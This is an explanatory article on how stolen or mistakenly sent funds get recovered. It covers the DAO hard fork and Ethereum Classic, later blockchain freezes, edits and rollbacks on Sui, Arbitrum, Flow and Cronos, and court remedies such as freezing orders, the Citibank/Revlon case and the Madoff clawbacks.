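The default also mattered. Anyone who installed the new version of Geth without changing its settings joined the fork, whereas miners who did nothing in the vote on the soft fork had counted as opponents.

In the first hours after the fork, roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain. That is better evidence than the coin vote, because mining costs money and a miner who chose the losing chain could lose income. For the same reason, it may reflect what miners expected more than what they wanted. At the mining pool ethpool, 65% of the votes opposed supporting the fork, but the pool joined because the other large pools were doing so.

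### How Ethereum Classic survived

The remaining miners kept the old chain going, and the exchange Poloniex listed its coins within days. The coins now had a price, so miners could sell what they earned. Some miners with no stake in The DAO switched to the old chain to defend its rules, according to Ethereum Classic (2025), the project that formed around that chain. Hacking Distributed had expected a minority chain to fail quickly unless opponents of Ethereum paid to keep it running, and thought it would be harmless once no exchange traded its coins.

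Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same number of coins on both chains. The attacker's 3.6 million coins were still in the Dark DAO on Ethereum Classic. By early September, all the coins on that chain were worth about $119 million. Morris put the attacker's share at around $7 million and reported that he could now sell some of it. The fork had cost him almost seven-eighths of the original $53 million, but he kept the rest because the people running Ethereum Classic had never installed the edit.

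The split caused trouble for other people too. A signed transfer was valid on both chains, so a supplier who was paid 10 ether on Ethereum could copy the transfer to Ethereum Classic and collect 10 coins there as well. Buterin warned anyone who wanted to use the old chain to guard against this.

Robin Hood also had coins on Ethereum Classic because it had drained the fund before the chains split. It sent 2.9 million of them to Poloniex to exchange for ether, which Junion describes as an attempt to push down the price. It had exchanged only 14% when Poloniex froze the rest. Poloniex later returned the frozen coins, and the group set up a refund contract for The DAO's investors on Ethereum Classic.

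Ethereum Classic still operates, but Sirer puts its total value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

### Should the code have been the final rule?

The day after the theft, Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter whose writer claimed to be the attacker. The writer argued that the code allowed repeated withdrawals and said they had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. The letter's digital signature was invalid, so anyone could have written it.

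Sirer, who had no money at stake, had already made a similar argument in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). He wasn't sure that the attack counted as a hack. Calling something a bug requires a description of what the program was supposed to do, and The DAO had none apart from its code. "The hacker read the fine print better than most," he wrote. Sirer thought the developers would happily have kept the attacker's money if he had lost it through his own mistake.

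By July, Sirer supported the hard fork. He told IBTimes that The DAO had been badly broken in several ways, and that undoing the damage so early in Ethereum's life would do the most good and set no precedent. His two positions can be reconciled. The DAO's investors may have agreed to accept whatever its code did, but miners and other users of Ethereum had made no such agreement with the attacker and could choose which software to run.

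People use a smart contract because they expect the network to carry it out as written. Sirer himself had asked how smart contracts would be any better than paper ones if people could reverse them. If a majority can undo a result it dislikes, everyone with money in a contract has to consider how popular they would be in a dispute. Van de Sande, who had tried hard to avoid the fork, feared a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take other people's property. But he also thought the debate had already shown that a majority could always edit balances, whether or not it did so this time.

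Supporters of Ethereum Classic rejected that. Their declaration of independence that August defended the old chain on the grounds that "the blockchain represents absolute truth" (Ethereum Classic, 2016). Buterin later said that such values, "pushed to such extremes, are silly".

Some critics cared more about who benefited from the fork than about the principle. One, in a comment reproduced by DAO Wiki, asked whether Ethereum would do this every time a smart contract failed, or only when insiders had money in it. Breitman noted that several people at the Foundation owned DAO tokens. She objected that the system depended on their good faith, though she didn't accuse anyone of lacking it.

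Buterin answered that a hard fork is more democratic than a soft fork because the whole community has to take part, not just a few miners. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork less favourably, as an emergency response that a small group of influential people organised and everyone else ratified by adopting the software. That seems closer to what happened. The vote was rushed and turnout was low, which made it a weak basis for taking $53 million, even from someone who was probably a thief.

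But people who objected to the fork could keep using the old chain with their balances intact, a protection that the losers of a political vote rarely have. The attacker also kept his balance on the old chain, worth about $7 million.

### What made the fork possible

The waiting period was probably the most important condition. The stolen ether stayed in one known account for all five weeks, so the developers could take it without harming anyone who had received it in good faith. If the attacker had sold it on an exchange on 17 June, it would have belonged to hundreds of buyers by July, and editing the ledger would have taken it from them to repay The DAO's investors. Binance's thieves faced no such delay in 2026 and were exchanging stablecoins for ether within minutes.

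The fund's tokens also made the ether easier to return, because they already showed how much each investor should get. The withdrawal contract could read this from the blockchain, so nobody had to collect and check victims' claims, as somebody must after most thefts.

The size of the theft also helped the fork win support. The attacker held about 5% of all ether, and another 10% was at risk, so many people who had never bought a DAO token had reason to worry about what the attacker might do with so much ether. A fund with 0.1% of all ether would have had just as good a moral case for a fork, but it would have struggled to persuade thousands of strangers to change their software.

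Finally, Ethereum was less than a year old. According to Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026), The DAO was almost the only application on it that attracted much interest, so a split would disrupt few other businesses. Buterin argued that a fork this early wouldn't set much of a precedent, and Ethereum has not made another edit of this kind to return stolen money.

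### What happened to the unclaimed ether

Before the fork, Hacking Distributed had criticized the plan for not specifying what would happen to unclaimed ether. A blog post shortly afterwards promised that anything left after 31 January 2017 would support the security of smart contracts. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* reports that almost everyone then forgot about the promise until a pseudonymous researcher, Fade, came across the post while looking through old contracts.

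On 29 January 2026, a group including Buterin and Griff Green, one of the curators, announced a security fund with more than 75,000 unclaimed ether, worth over $220 million at the time. About 70,500 of this was what late investors had paid above the original token price. The rest, worth about 4,600 ether, was mostly DAO tokens that people had sent to the wrong address.

Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) explains that the fund will stake most of this money, about 69,420 ether, by depositing it with validators to earn rewards. It will give away the income, estimated at $8 million a year, without spending the staked ether, which the original owners can still claim. Green still hears from investors who want their ordinary refunds, and that money remains in a separate pool.

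The price of ether has since fallen to about $1,670, so the 75,000 ether is now worth roughly $125 million. Security groups could use the income. In November, Harrison (2026) reported in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that the Security Alliance, which Unchained had listed as a possible recipient, was struggling to raise money.

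## Later decisions to rewrite a blockchain's record or leave it alone

Ethereum hasn't repeated the edit that undid The DAO theft, but several other blockchains have since found ways to recover stolen money. Sui edited only the thief's balances. Arbitrum let a small committee act before consulting token holders, while Cronos discarded nearly two hours of everybody's transactions. The method largely determines who besides the thief loses money.

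### Sui's vote to return $162 million

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on the Sui blockchain. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the attacker was slow to exchange the money, and that Sui's validators froze $162 million (73%) of it.

They did this by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. On Ethereum, a single validator who disagrees can still put such a transaction in a block. But a transaction on Sui needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of all deposits, so validators with a third can stop it.

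The freeze left the tokens at the attacker's addresses. To return them, validators had to install software that would accept a transfer the attacker hadn't signed. They voted on this, with votes weighted by deposits. The organisers had allowed a week but closed the vote after two days, on 29 May, because validators with more than 90% of the deposits had voted in favour. Fewer than 1% of validators voted against. The money was to go to a wallet that needs several people's signatures and from there to Cetus's customers. Cetus covered the missing $61 million from its own funds and a loan from the Sui Foundation.

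Ethereum's fork produced a rival chain, Ethereum Classic, but Sui's vote didn't. Because of the same two-thirds rule, opponents with less than 10% of the deposits couldn't have approved any transactions on the old version.

Aryan Sheikhalian, head of research at the venture capital firm CMT Digital, told Jakobson that he worried about the precedent. Without rules set in advance, validators have to judge each theft under pressure, and the next intervention may be harder to justify. He didn't see a threat to decentralisation, because the validators had agreed among themselves. He said that acting on a government's request "would have been a different story".

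### Polygon's plan for $6.8 million

Polygon, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, is preparing a similar edit for a much smaller sum. In November 2026 its developers proposed recovering about $6.8 million in POL, the network's own coin, from five blocked addresses. Four are connected with security breaches at Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and one with a breach at Binance.

According to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026), the new software will reject anything signed with the existing keys to those addresses and install a small program at each one. Anyone can then run the program, but it sends the coins only to a recovery address that the developers have fixed in advance, one for the Polymarket coins and another for the Binance coins.

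Polygon Labs, the company behind the software, planned a test for 3 December and aims to change the live network on 10 December, so nothing has been recovered under the proposal yet.

### How Arbitrum's council moved 30,766 ether

Arbitrum One processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum but depends on contracts on Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of its Security Council can change those contracts in an emergency without anyone else's approval.

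On 18 April 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token called rsETH. BitPinas' *Arbitrum Freezes $70M from KelpDAO Exploit, Intercepting North Korean Hackers* (2026) reports that analysts and police attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. About a quarter of the money, 30,766 ether, was at an address on Arbitrum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued this ether at $71.1 million.

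The council didn't have the thieves' key, but it controlled the route by which instructions reach Arbitrum from Ethereum. They pass through a contract called the Inbox, which records who sent them. A notice on Arbitrum's forum, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains what the council did:

1. It replaced the Inbox with a version that could name any address as the sender.
2. It sent an instruction that appeared to come from the thieves' address and transferred the ether to a new address ending in "DA0".
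3. It put the original Inbox back.

These steps ran as one indivisible operation, so nobody could use the altered contract between them. The operation removed no blocks, and Arbitrum's ledger records the transfer of ether as if the thieves had sent it from their address.

The council must have acted on the evening of 20 April, two to three days after the theft. The notice gives the time of the operation as 11:26 p.m. on 21 April in New York, but The Block had already published its report at 12:26 a.m. that day.

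Arbitrum calls this a freeze, and in effect it was, because only another decision by Arbitrum's governing bodies can release the ether. But the same technique could have sent the ether anywhere. In a forum reply to the notice, Robby Greenfield praised the result but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address this way. The council later removed the function, but could restore it with nine signatures, the same number it used to add it.

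Greenfield also gave an example of the opposite problem, from the same crisis. The lending platform Aave needed to change its risk settings, but its slower voting process couldn't keep up while about $8 billion was exposed. Other people on the forum asked when the council may act, who may request it and whether the police had done so here. BitPinas reports that the council had input from law enforcement. By Sheikhalian's standard, that input makes the case more troubling than Sui's, though advice from the police is weaker than an order.

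### North Korea's creditors claim the ether

Moving the ether created a new problem by giving other claimants someone to sue, which they had lacked while the thieves controlled it. Its release now depended on a vote by Arbitrum's token holders, known collectively as the Arbitrum DAO, and claimants could try to stop them from releasing it.

On 30 April 2026, lawyers for people who had won American judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on the DAO. The notice, posted by Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, lists three judgments from 2010, 2015 and 2016. They total about $877 million before interest, roughly 12 times the value of the ether.

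A creditor with an American judgment can often collect it from the debtor's property in someone else's hands. The notice treated the ether as property in which North Korea had an interest, presumably because the theft had been attributed to its hackers. One objection is that a thief doesn't normally come to own what he steals, so the ether should still belong to the victims. But the notice forbade the DAO to move the ether in the meantime, and anyone who disobeyed risked contempt of court.

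One participant abstained from the preliminary vote in *[Constitutional] AIP* because of the legal risk, although they said they wanted to help the recovery.

The court then allowed a compromise. Under the order quoted in the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP*, voting on the transfer or carrying it out wouldn't violate the notice, provided the ether went to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, where the restraint would still apply. On 11 May, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, rewrote the release proposal so that Aave LLC would hold the ether while the court considered who should get it.

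The governance team of L2BEAT, a group that monitors networks like Arbitrum, voted for the transfer in *[Constitutional] AIP*. It argued that the court hadn't compelled the DAO to take this course. That argument understates the pressure on the DAO, since the notice threatened contempt and the safe option was the one the judge had approved.

Another participant noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether (about $100) less than the proposal had promised. The difference was apparently the network fee, which had to come from the account being emptied, but he doubted that a court would accept this explanation. Someone else replied that the DAO could easily repay the fee separately, but the discussion suggests how careful people had become.

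### The vote on Binance's tokens

The council used the same method after the Binance theft in October 2026, but acted much faster. According to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), it acted at 8:08 a.m. Hong Kong time on 30 October, about four hours after the thieves began emptying Binance's wallets. The council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the DAO's voting token. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) put the total at $30 million.

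Taking the ARB also stopped the thieves from using it to vote on Arbitrum's proposals, including the one on whether to return the money. Constitutional proposals like that one need a quorum of at least 150 million ARB, and the thieves had almost exactly half that amount.

Binance asked for the tokens back on 5 November. It estimated the process would take about 49 days, which matches the stages in Arbitrum's rules: a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, a three-day wait, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days before the transfer. The council could seize the tokens in hours because it skipped these stages. Three Binance companies also offered to cover, without limit, losses that the release might cause the Arbitrum Foundation, council members or Offchain Labs, which develops the network. Banks ask for a similar promise before they return a recalled wire.

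By 2 December holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, enough to reach the quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December. Even if the proposal passes, the tokens can't move before about 22 December.

The transfer must also comply with any court orders. CoinLab mentions an injunction issued in Abu Dhabi on 18 November and a hearing about it on 1 December. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance had obtained a worldwide order from the Abu Dhabi courts. If the injunction and the worldwide order are the same, Binance may need the court's permission to receive its own money.

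No outside creditor seems to have claimed the Binance tokens so far. But the FBI attributes this theft to North Korea too, so the people who claimed KelpDAO's ether could make the same argument about these tokens.

### Why Flow dropped its rollback

A rollback requires only a time to restore the blockchain to, not the list of the thief's addresses that a targeted edit needs. The people running the Flow blockchain planned a rollback in December 2025 but then decided against it.

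On 26 December an attacker found a way to copy tokens on the Flow network. Flow's software is supposed to let people move tokens but never copy them. He got around this by disguising tokens as ordinary data, which the software allowed to be copied. Flow (2026) explains in its technical post-mortem that he doubled small amounts 42 times, enough to turn 0.02 FLOW, the network's own coin, into almost 88 billion.

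Validators stopped the network just under six hours after the attacker began. By then he had moved about $3.9 million to other blockchains through bridges, services that take tokens on one chain and pay out an equivalent amount on another. He had also sent 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW to exchanges.

Restoring the Flow blockchain to its state before the attack would have erased the counterfeit tokens in one step, but also six hours of legitimate transactions. Bridges had a worse problem, because a rollback of Flow can't change anything on another chain.

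Suppose a customer sends $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours. The bridge locks her tokens on Flow and pays her $1,000 on Ethereum. After the rollback, the tokens are back in her Flow account and she still has the money on Ethereum, so the bridge has lost $1,000. If a customer instead sent $1,000 from Ethereum to Flow, her money is locked on Ethereum and the tokens she received on Flow no longer exist.

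Exchanges would face the same mismatch. If a customer deposited genuine FLOW, sold it and withdrew dollars, the rollback would return his FLOW but not the exchange's dollars. The attacker would keep whatever he had already moved off Flow. A rollback could therefore leave bridges and exchanges trying to recover money from honest customers, without recovering the $3.9 million.

After consulting exchanges and bridge operators, Flow chose an "Isolated Recovery Plan" to avoid these mismatches. The plan kept all legitimate transactions, restricted 1,060 addresses when the network restarted on 29 December, and gave a governance council temporary powers to find and destroy the counterfeits. More than 99.99% of accounts could operate normally that day, though part of the network stayed read-only until 2 January.

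This was easier for Flow than it would be after most thefts. About 98.7% of the counterfeit FLOW had never left the attacker's accounts, and nobody had a legitimate claim to it, so validators could destroy it without deciding whom to repay.

The $3.9 million probably understates the harm because it covers only what crossed the bridges. It leaves out any losses to people who bought counterfeit coins, or sold real ones after the price fell. Flow says most of the deposits at exchanges were frozen on arrival, but it also lists heavy selling of counterfeit FLOW there in its own timeline. Exchanges had returned 484 million of the 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW deposited with them by the January post-mortem.

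### Cronos discards two hours and Zano a month

Eight months later Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, went through with a rollback. On 30 August 2026 an attacker emptied Tectonic, the largest lending platform on Cronos, which held nearly half of the chain's deposits.

Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs the attack from a copy of the records that Cronos later discarded. Tectonic lends to people who put up collateral. The attacker deposited $5 million, borrowed TONIC, the platform's own thinly traded token, and added it to his collateral so he could borrow more, repeating this 98 times in a single transaction. Then he bought enough TONIC to drive its price up almost 300-fold. At that price his collateral was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and at 12:49 UTC he borrowed everything that Tectonic's nine markets could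 lend.

The Cronos team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes. Validators stopped the chain 103 minutes after the main withdrawal, 83 seconds after the attacker's last batch had crossed a bridge. Cronos Network (2026) described the halt as "a validator-consensus emergency action". The validators restarted the chain that evening, at 23:49 UTC, from the block before the attack. The rollback discarded 10,961 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes of transactions, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

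Press reports gave very different figures for the loss. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, used one in the headline and another in the article. They measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $74–76 million | Stablecoins that the attacker sent to one wallet, where most early counts stopped |
| $120.4 million | Everything the attacker took, including $44.7 million sent to a contract |
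| $111.2 million | The part still on Cronos at the halt, which the rollback reversed |
| $8.3–9.2 million | The part that had already left |

The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit* gave an early count of $68.7 million frozen on Cronos and $6.29 million on Ethereum. Cronos puts the amount that escaped at $9.19 million. Bitquery's figure of $8.3 million is the value of the ether that arrived in four wallets, so fees and bad exchange rates may explain some of the difference.

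The rollback therefore reversed about 92% of the theft. It also returned the attacker's own $5 million, because he had brought it to Cronos the day before. By early September he had sent Tornado Cash almost all the ether that the rollback did not recover.

Many people besides the attacker had used Cronos during those two hours. In one pool for trading TONIC, Bitquery counted 638 trades by 236 addresses within 17 minutes, only three of them by the attacker. Most of the others seem to have come from automated traders chasing the price. Any profits they still held on Cronos disappeared, as did any ordinary payments made during those two hours.

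Cronos defended the decision by arguing that restarting without restoring the old balances would have left the borrowed assets with the attacker. A targeted edit like Sui's was another option, though it would have been harder here because the attacker had put about $60 million into a trading pool that other people also used and had sold some of the stolen coins to strangers. But much of the rest was at a handful of addresses, including $42 million at one contract, and an edit could have taken that without affecting anyone else's transactions.

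The bridge problem that worried Flow also affected Cronos. Bitquery found that Tectonic's markets had their funds back after the restart, but the attacker still had over $8 million on Ethereum. Someone else must have covered that loss, presumably whoever backs the bridge or the tokens that crossed it. More than a week after the restart, Cronos was still working with bridges and exchanges to reconcile their records.

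In September 2026, Zano, a blockchain that hides who pays whom and how much, discarded about a month of its history, nearly 400 times as long as the period Cronos erased. Zano's privacy may make a targeted edit much harder, because nobody can look up where the bad coins went. But a rollback that long also erases a great many legitimate payments.

### Ethereum's refusals

Ethereum did not repeat the 2016 edit after several later losses. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* lists $180 million locked in 2017 in wallets made by the company Parity, $620 million stolen from the Ronin bridge in 2022, and the losses at another bridge, Multichain, in 2023. Ethereum didn't intervene after the Bybit theft in 2025 either.

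Parity had the best case for an edit. A user had accidentally disabled code that many wallets depended on, and the ether in them has been stuck ever since. The ether hadn't moved, no thief was trying to move it, and its owners were known. Those affected included Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum. An edit wouldn't have taken anything from anyone. Ethereum's users still declined, which suggests they were defending a principle, or at least feared many later requests.

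The Bybit theft was much larger than the DAO theft but harder to undo, because the thieves could move the ether at once, whereas the DAO's attacker had to leave his in place for weeks. Developers would have needed to write and test an edit and persuade thousands of operators to install it, while the thieves kept moving the ether to new addresses.

A rollback would have made it unnecessary to chase the stolen funds, but it would have harmed many other people. Apart from its bridges, Ethereum is connected to the banking system through stablecoins. If a customer had exchanged 1 million USDC for dollars after the theft, a rollback would have returned her tokens and let her keep the dollars. Circle would have had to recover the money from her or bear the loss.

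Blockworks calls an intervention technically infeasible but concedes later in the same article that a rollback isn't strictly impossible. It mentions that Bitcoin discarded blocks in 2010 after a bug created coins out of nothing. Daodu explains more convincingly that Bitcoin and Ethereum are hard to roll back deliberately because so many independent miners or validators would have to agree. Far fewer people needed to agree in 2010.

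### THORChain's one-vote margin

THORChain lets people exchange coins on one blockchain for coins on another, such as ether for bitcoin. It has no company that could close a thief's account, but the people who run its computers can pause trading in a coin. They voted 19 to 18 to reopen trading in ether.

A pause can't return stolen money. It can only block one route for moving it, and it blocks honest traders too. Blocking that route still matters, because a thief who swaps his coins for bitcoin ends up on a chain that has no council and no practical way to edit his balance. 蕃新聞 links to a report that the Binance thieves had exchanged 80% of their stolen SOL, the Solana blockchain's coin, for bitcoin through THORChain.

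The margin was one, so trading would have stayed closed if a single operator had changed sides. The operators evidently disagreed about whether their network should be neutral.

### Which factors go with intervention

| Case | Sum | Delay | Method | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 2017 | $180 million | – | None | Ethereum's users | Still locked |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | – | None | Ethereum's users | No edit |
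| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | – | None | Ethereum's users | No edit |
| Sui, May 2025 | $162 million of $223 million | 7 days to end of vote | Targeted edit | Validators, over 90% of deposits | Validators approved return |
| Flow, December 2025 | $3.9 million escaped | 6 hours to halt | Destroying counterfeits after dropping a rollback | Validators and a council | Honest transactions kept |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | $71 million of $292 million | 2–3 days | Forced transfer | Council, 9 of 12 needed | Creditors claim the ether |
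| Cronos, August 2026 | $111 million of $120 million | 103 minutes to halt | Rollback of 2 hours | Validators | About 92% reversed |
| Zano, September 2026 | – | About a month | Rollback | Network operators | A month of history discarded |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | $30 million | 4 hours | Forced transfer | Council, then token holders | Release not yet carried out |
| Polygon, planned for December 2026 | $6.8 million | Over a month for the Binance coins | Targeted edit | Developers and validators | Not yet carried out |
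| THORChain | No fixed sum | – | Pause in trading | Operators, 19 to 18 | Trading reopened |

There are only 11 cases here, and they aren't a random sample, because thefts after which nobody proposed an intervention are less likely to be reported than rollbacks. Three of the four refusals also come from Ethereum, so they may reflect one community's habits more than a general rule. The table can't show how likely a blockchain is to intervene after a theft, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

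Intervention is easier when there are few decision-makers. Nine people could move the ether on Arbitrum in a few hours, and validators on Sui could agree within days. But a small group may still decide against intervening, as THORChain's did in a vote involving only 37 operators.

An edit or rollback can recover money only if it is still on the chain. Neither could reach the $9 million that had left Cronos or the $3.9 million that had left Flow. Parity's ether never left Ethereum, but Ethereum's users still refused to edit the record.

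The size of a loss relative to the chain only partly explains these decisions. It fits the interventions over Cronos, where the attacker took almost half of all deposits, and The DAO, which held about 15% of all ether. It also fits Ethereum's refusals to intervene after the Parity, Ronin and Bybit losses, each worth less than 1% of all ether. But Arbitrum's council acted with $30 million at stake on a network that holds billions, and Polygon is preparing to change its software with $6.8 million at stake.

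The method probably accounts for these exceptions. Moving a thief's coins from one address has very little direct effect on other users, so a fairly small theft can justify it, whereas a rollback harms everyone who used the chain that day and is hard to defend unless the loss threatens the chain itself. Some evidence suggests that the narrower methods also work at least as well. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compared emergency interventions by how much of a system they affected. Those aimed at a single account or module contained losses at least as often as those that stopped a whole protocol or network, and they were slightly faster at the median. This may be partly because the cases were easier, since a team can target one account only when it knows which account has the money.

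## Court orders, forfeiture and negotiated returns

Sometimes the record-keeper won't help. A bank may pay out the money after receiving a recall, as Bangladesh Bank says RCBC did, or an exchange may refuse to say who owns an account. A judge can order either to hold the money and name the customer, and anyone who disobeys risks a fine or prison. A judge can also decide who owns the money, which banks and token issuers usually prefer not to do.

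Courts give orders to people and companies, so an order to hand over bitcoin at a private address cannot be carried out until the authorities find the key or someone who has it.

### How a freezing order works

A freezing order stops a defendant from moving assets before a trial. English courts have granted them since the 1970s, and in a 2019 case, *AA v Persons Unknown*, the court applied similar methods to bitcoin. Hackers had locked a Canadian insurance company's computers with malicious software. The company's own insurer, an English firm, paid $950,000 in bitcoin to get them unlocked, then went to court to get the money back.

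The insurer first needed evidence of where the money was, so it hired Chainalysis, which traced 96 of the 109.25 bitcoin to an address at the exchange Bitfinex. A claimant puts findings like these in a sworn statement. To get an ordinary freezing order, she must show that she has a good arguable case, that the defendant has assets, and that there is a real risk he will hide or spend them before the trial. The order then covers his assets in general, up to the value of her claim. The insurer wanted an injunction over those 96 bitcoin specifically, on the ground that it still owned them.

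The judge hears the claimant alone, because a thief who knew about the hearing could empty the account first. In return, the claimant must tell the judge about any weaknesses in her case that the defendant would have raised. She must also promise to pay for any harm the order causes if it turns out to be wrong, much as a bank gives an indemnity when it recalls a wire. The judge sets a second hearing, often within two weeks, at which the defendant can object.

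Nobody knew who the hackers were, so the insurer sued "persons unknown". English judges allow this if the claim describes the defendants precisely enough to tell who is covered, for example as the people who demanded a particular ransom. In 2017 the High Court had granted a worldwide freezing order against unidentified hackers who broke into a company's email and sent payment instructions to its bank.

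The claimant then has to serve the order, or formally deliver it. She can email an unknown thief or, as a judge allowed in 2022, send a token carrying the documents to his blockchain address. Serving the exchange matters much more, because once it knows about the order, helping the thief withdraw the coins could put it in contempt of court. The freeze can therefore work before anyone knows the thief's name. An exchange abroad may argue that an English judge has no power over it, and the claimant may then need a second order from a local court.

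Exchanges usually have a customer's passport, bank details and login records, and a judge can order them to disclose these. Since October 2022, English court rules have made it easier to bring such requests against companies abroad. The named customer may be a money mule, and then the claimant has to follow the money to the next account and request disclosure again. Even if she finds the thief, she can only keep the assets frozen until she wins the case or he gives up.

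### Tokens as property in English law

The insurer could claim those particular bitcoin only if English law treated bitcoin as property. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, English law traditionally divided personal property into two categories. "Things in possession" are physical objects, such as a bicycle. "Things in action" are rights that the owner enforces by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin fits neither category, because it isn't a physical object and nobody owes its holder anything.

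The judge in the 2019 case treated bitcoin as property anyway, and other judges did the same. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that Parliament confirm that a third category exists. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in force since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither of the old categories. According to CryptoSlate's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, the Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland.

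The Act leaves the courts to decide whether a particular token is property. Hogan Lovells' *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 comes into force* describes the Act as confirming the existing position. That seems right, since a claimant who wins under the Act would probably have won before it. The main change is that a defendant can no longer waste time arguing about the two old categories.

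Property status matters a great deal if the thief is bankrupt. Suppose he owes $10 million in total and his only asset is $1 million in bitcoin, which he stole from a shopkeeper. If the bitcoin still belongs to her, she gets all of it. If she only has a claim against him for $1 million, she shares the bitcoin with his other creditors and gets $100,000.

A claimant still has to prove that the coins are hers. In 2024 Fabrizio D'Aloia, who had lost about £2.5 million to a scam, took the Thai exchange Bitkub to trial in London. The judge accepted that Tether's USDT could be property. But D'Aloia's experts couldn't show that any of his tokens had reached the Bitkub account, so he lost that claim.

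### When a recipient may keep the money

Somebody who receives money by mistake usually has to return it. In *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, the American appeal judge Park (2022) calls this a "commonsense rule". The same is broadly true of stolen money, but the law protects some people who acted in good faith. If a thief spends the builder's $50,000 on a van, an honest dealer can normally keep the money because he gave the van in exchange. In England, a person who receives money by mistake and spends it on something she wouldn't otherwise have bought may also have a defence if she didn't know about the mistake.

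Another exception protects people who were already owed the money. A mistaken payment by Citibank in August 2020 tested how far that exception extends. The bank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), it sent more than $900 million of its own money, enough to pay off the loan. Its staff had misunderstood a setting in the payment software, and three people had approved the transfer.

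Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but investment managers for the others refused to return more than $500 million. The managers relied on a New York rule called "discharge for value", which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor didn't know about the mistake and didn't cause it.

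In February 2021 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled for the lenders. According to Loeb & Loeb's (2022) summary, Revlon owed the lenders exactly the amounts they received, and they had done nothing to bring about the transfer and had no notice of the mistake. The judge found convincing their testimony that they had thought Revlon was repaying the loan early (*In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, S.D.N.Y. 2021). That account was more believable because every payment matched the debt to the cent.

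The appeal court overturned this in September 2022 for two separate reasons. It held that the rule protected only creditors whose debt was already due, and Revlon's loan wasn't due until 2023. The majority also thought the lenders should have been suspicious, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and hadn't given the required notice of an early repayment. The lenders could easily have asked Citibank about the payment.

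The lower court had doubted that the lenders should have suspected such a large mistake by a major bank. But Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) lists five other publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, which weakens the argument that nobody could have suspected an error. However, if creditors have to investigate every surprising payment, they can't safely spend the money, and finality is supposed to prevent that uncertainty.

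Citibank took 25 months to win its case, although it knew exactly who had the money and all the recipients were solvent firms in the United States. The mistake was entirely Citibank's own. Knight Capital's trading mistake was just as obvious, but its trading partners had given it shares at plausible prices, so they kept the money it had paid.

### Recovering fake profits from Madoff's customers

The lenders in the Citibank case knew within a day that the bank wanted its money back, but some of Bernard Madoff's customers had held their profits for years before they learned that the money had come from other customers.

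Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, while telling thousands of investors that he was trading shares for them. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, a court-appointed trustee, Irving Picard, compared what each customer had put in with what they had taken out, and ignored the profits on their account statements.

Suppose one customer deposited $1 million and withdrew $1.6 million. She did nothing wrong, but $600,000 of what she withdrew was other people's money. Another customer deposited $1 million and withdrew nothing. He has a claim for that $1 million, even if his last statement showed a balance of $2 million.

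Under American bankruptcy law, a recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that she gave value for it. If a Madoff customer deposited $1 million and withdrew $1.6 million, her deposit counts as value, so she can keep the first $1 million. The other $600,000 is fake profit, which doesn't count because Madoff never made the trades that were supposed to earn it. But the courts limited claims against innocent customers to withdrawals made in the two years before the collapse. If she withdrew $400,000 in those two years and the rest earlier, she had to return that $400,000 and could keep the other $200,000 of fake profit.

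Having to return the money is hard on someone who retired on it and has already spent it, and Picard dropped some claims against people who could show that repaying would ruin them. But if she keeps the $600,000, someone who lost his savings in effect pays for her retirement. If she returns it, she will still have recovered everything she originally invested, while many other investors haven't.

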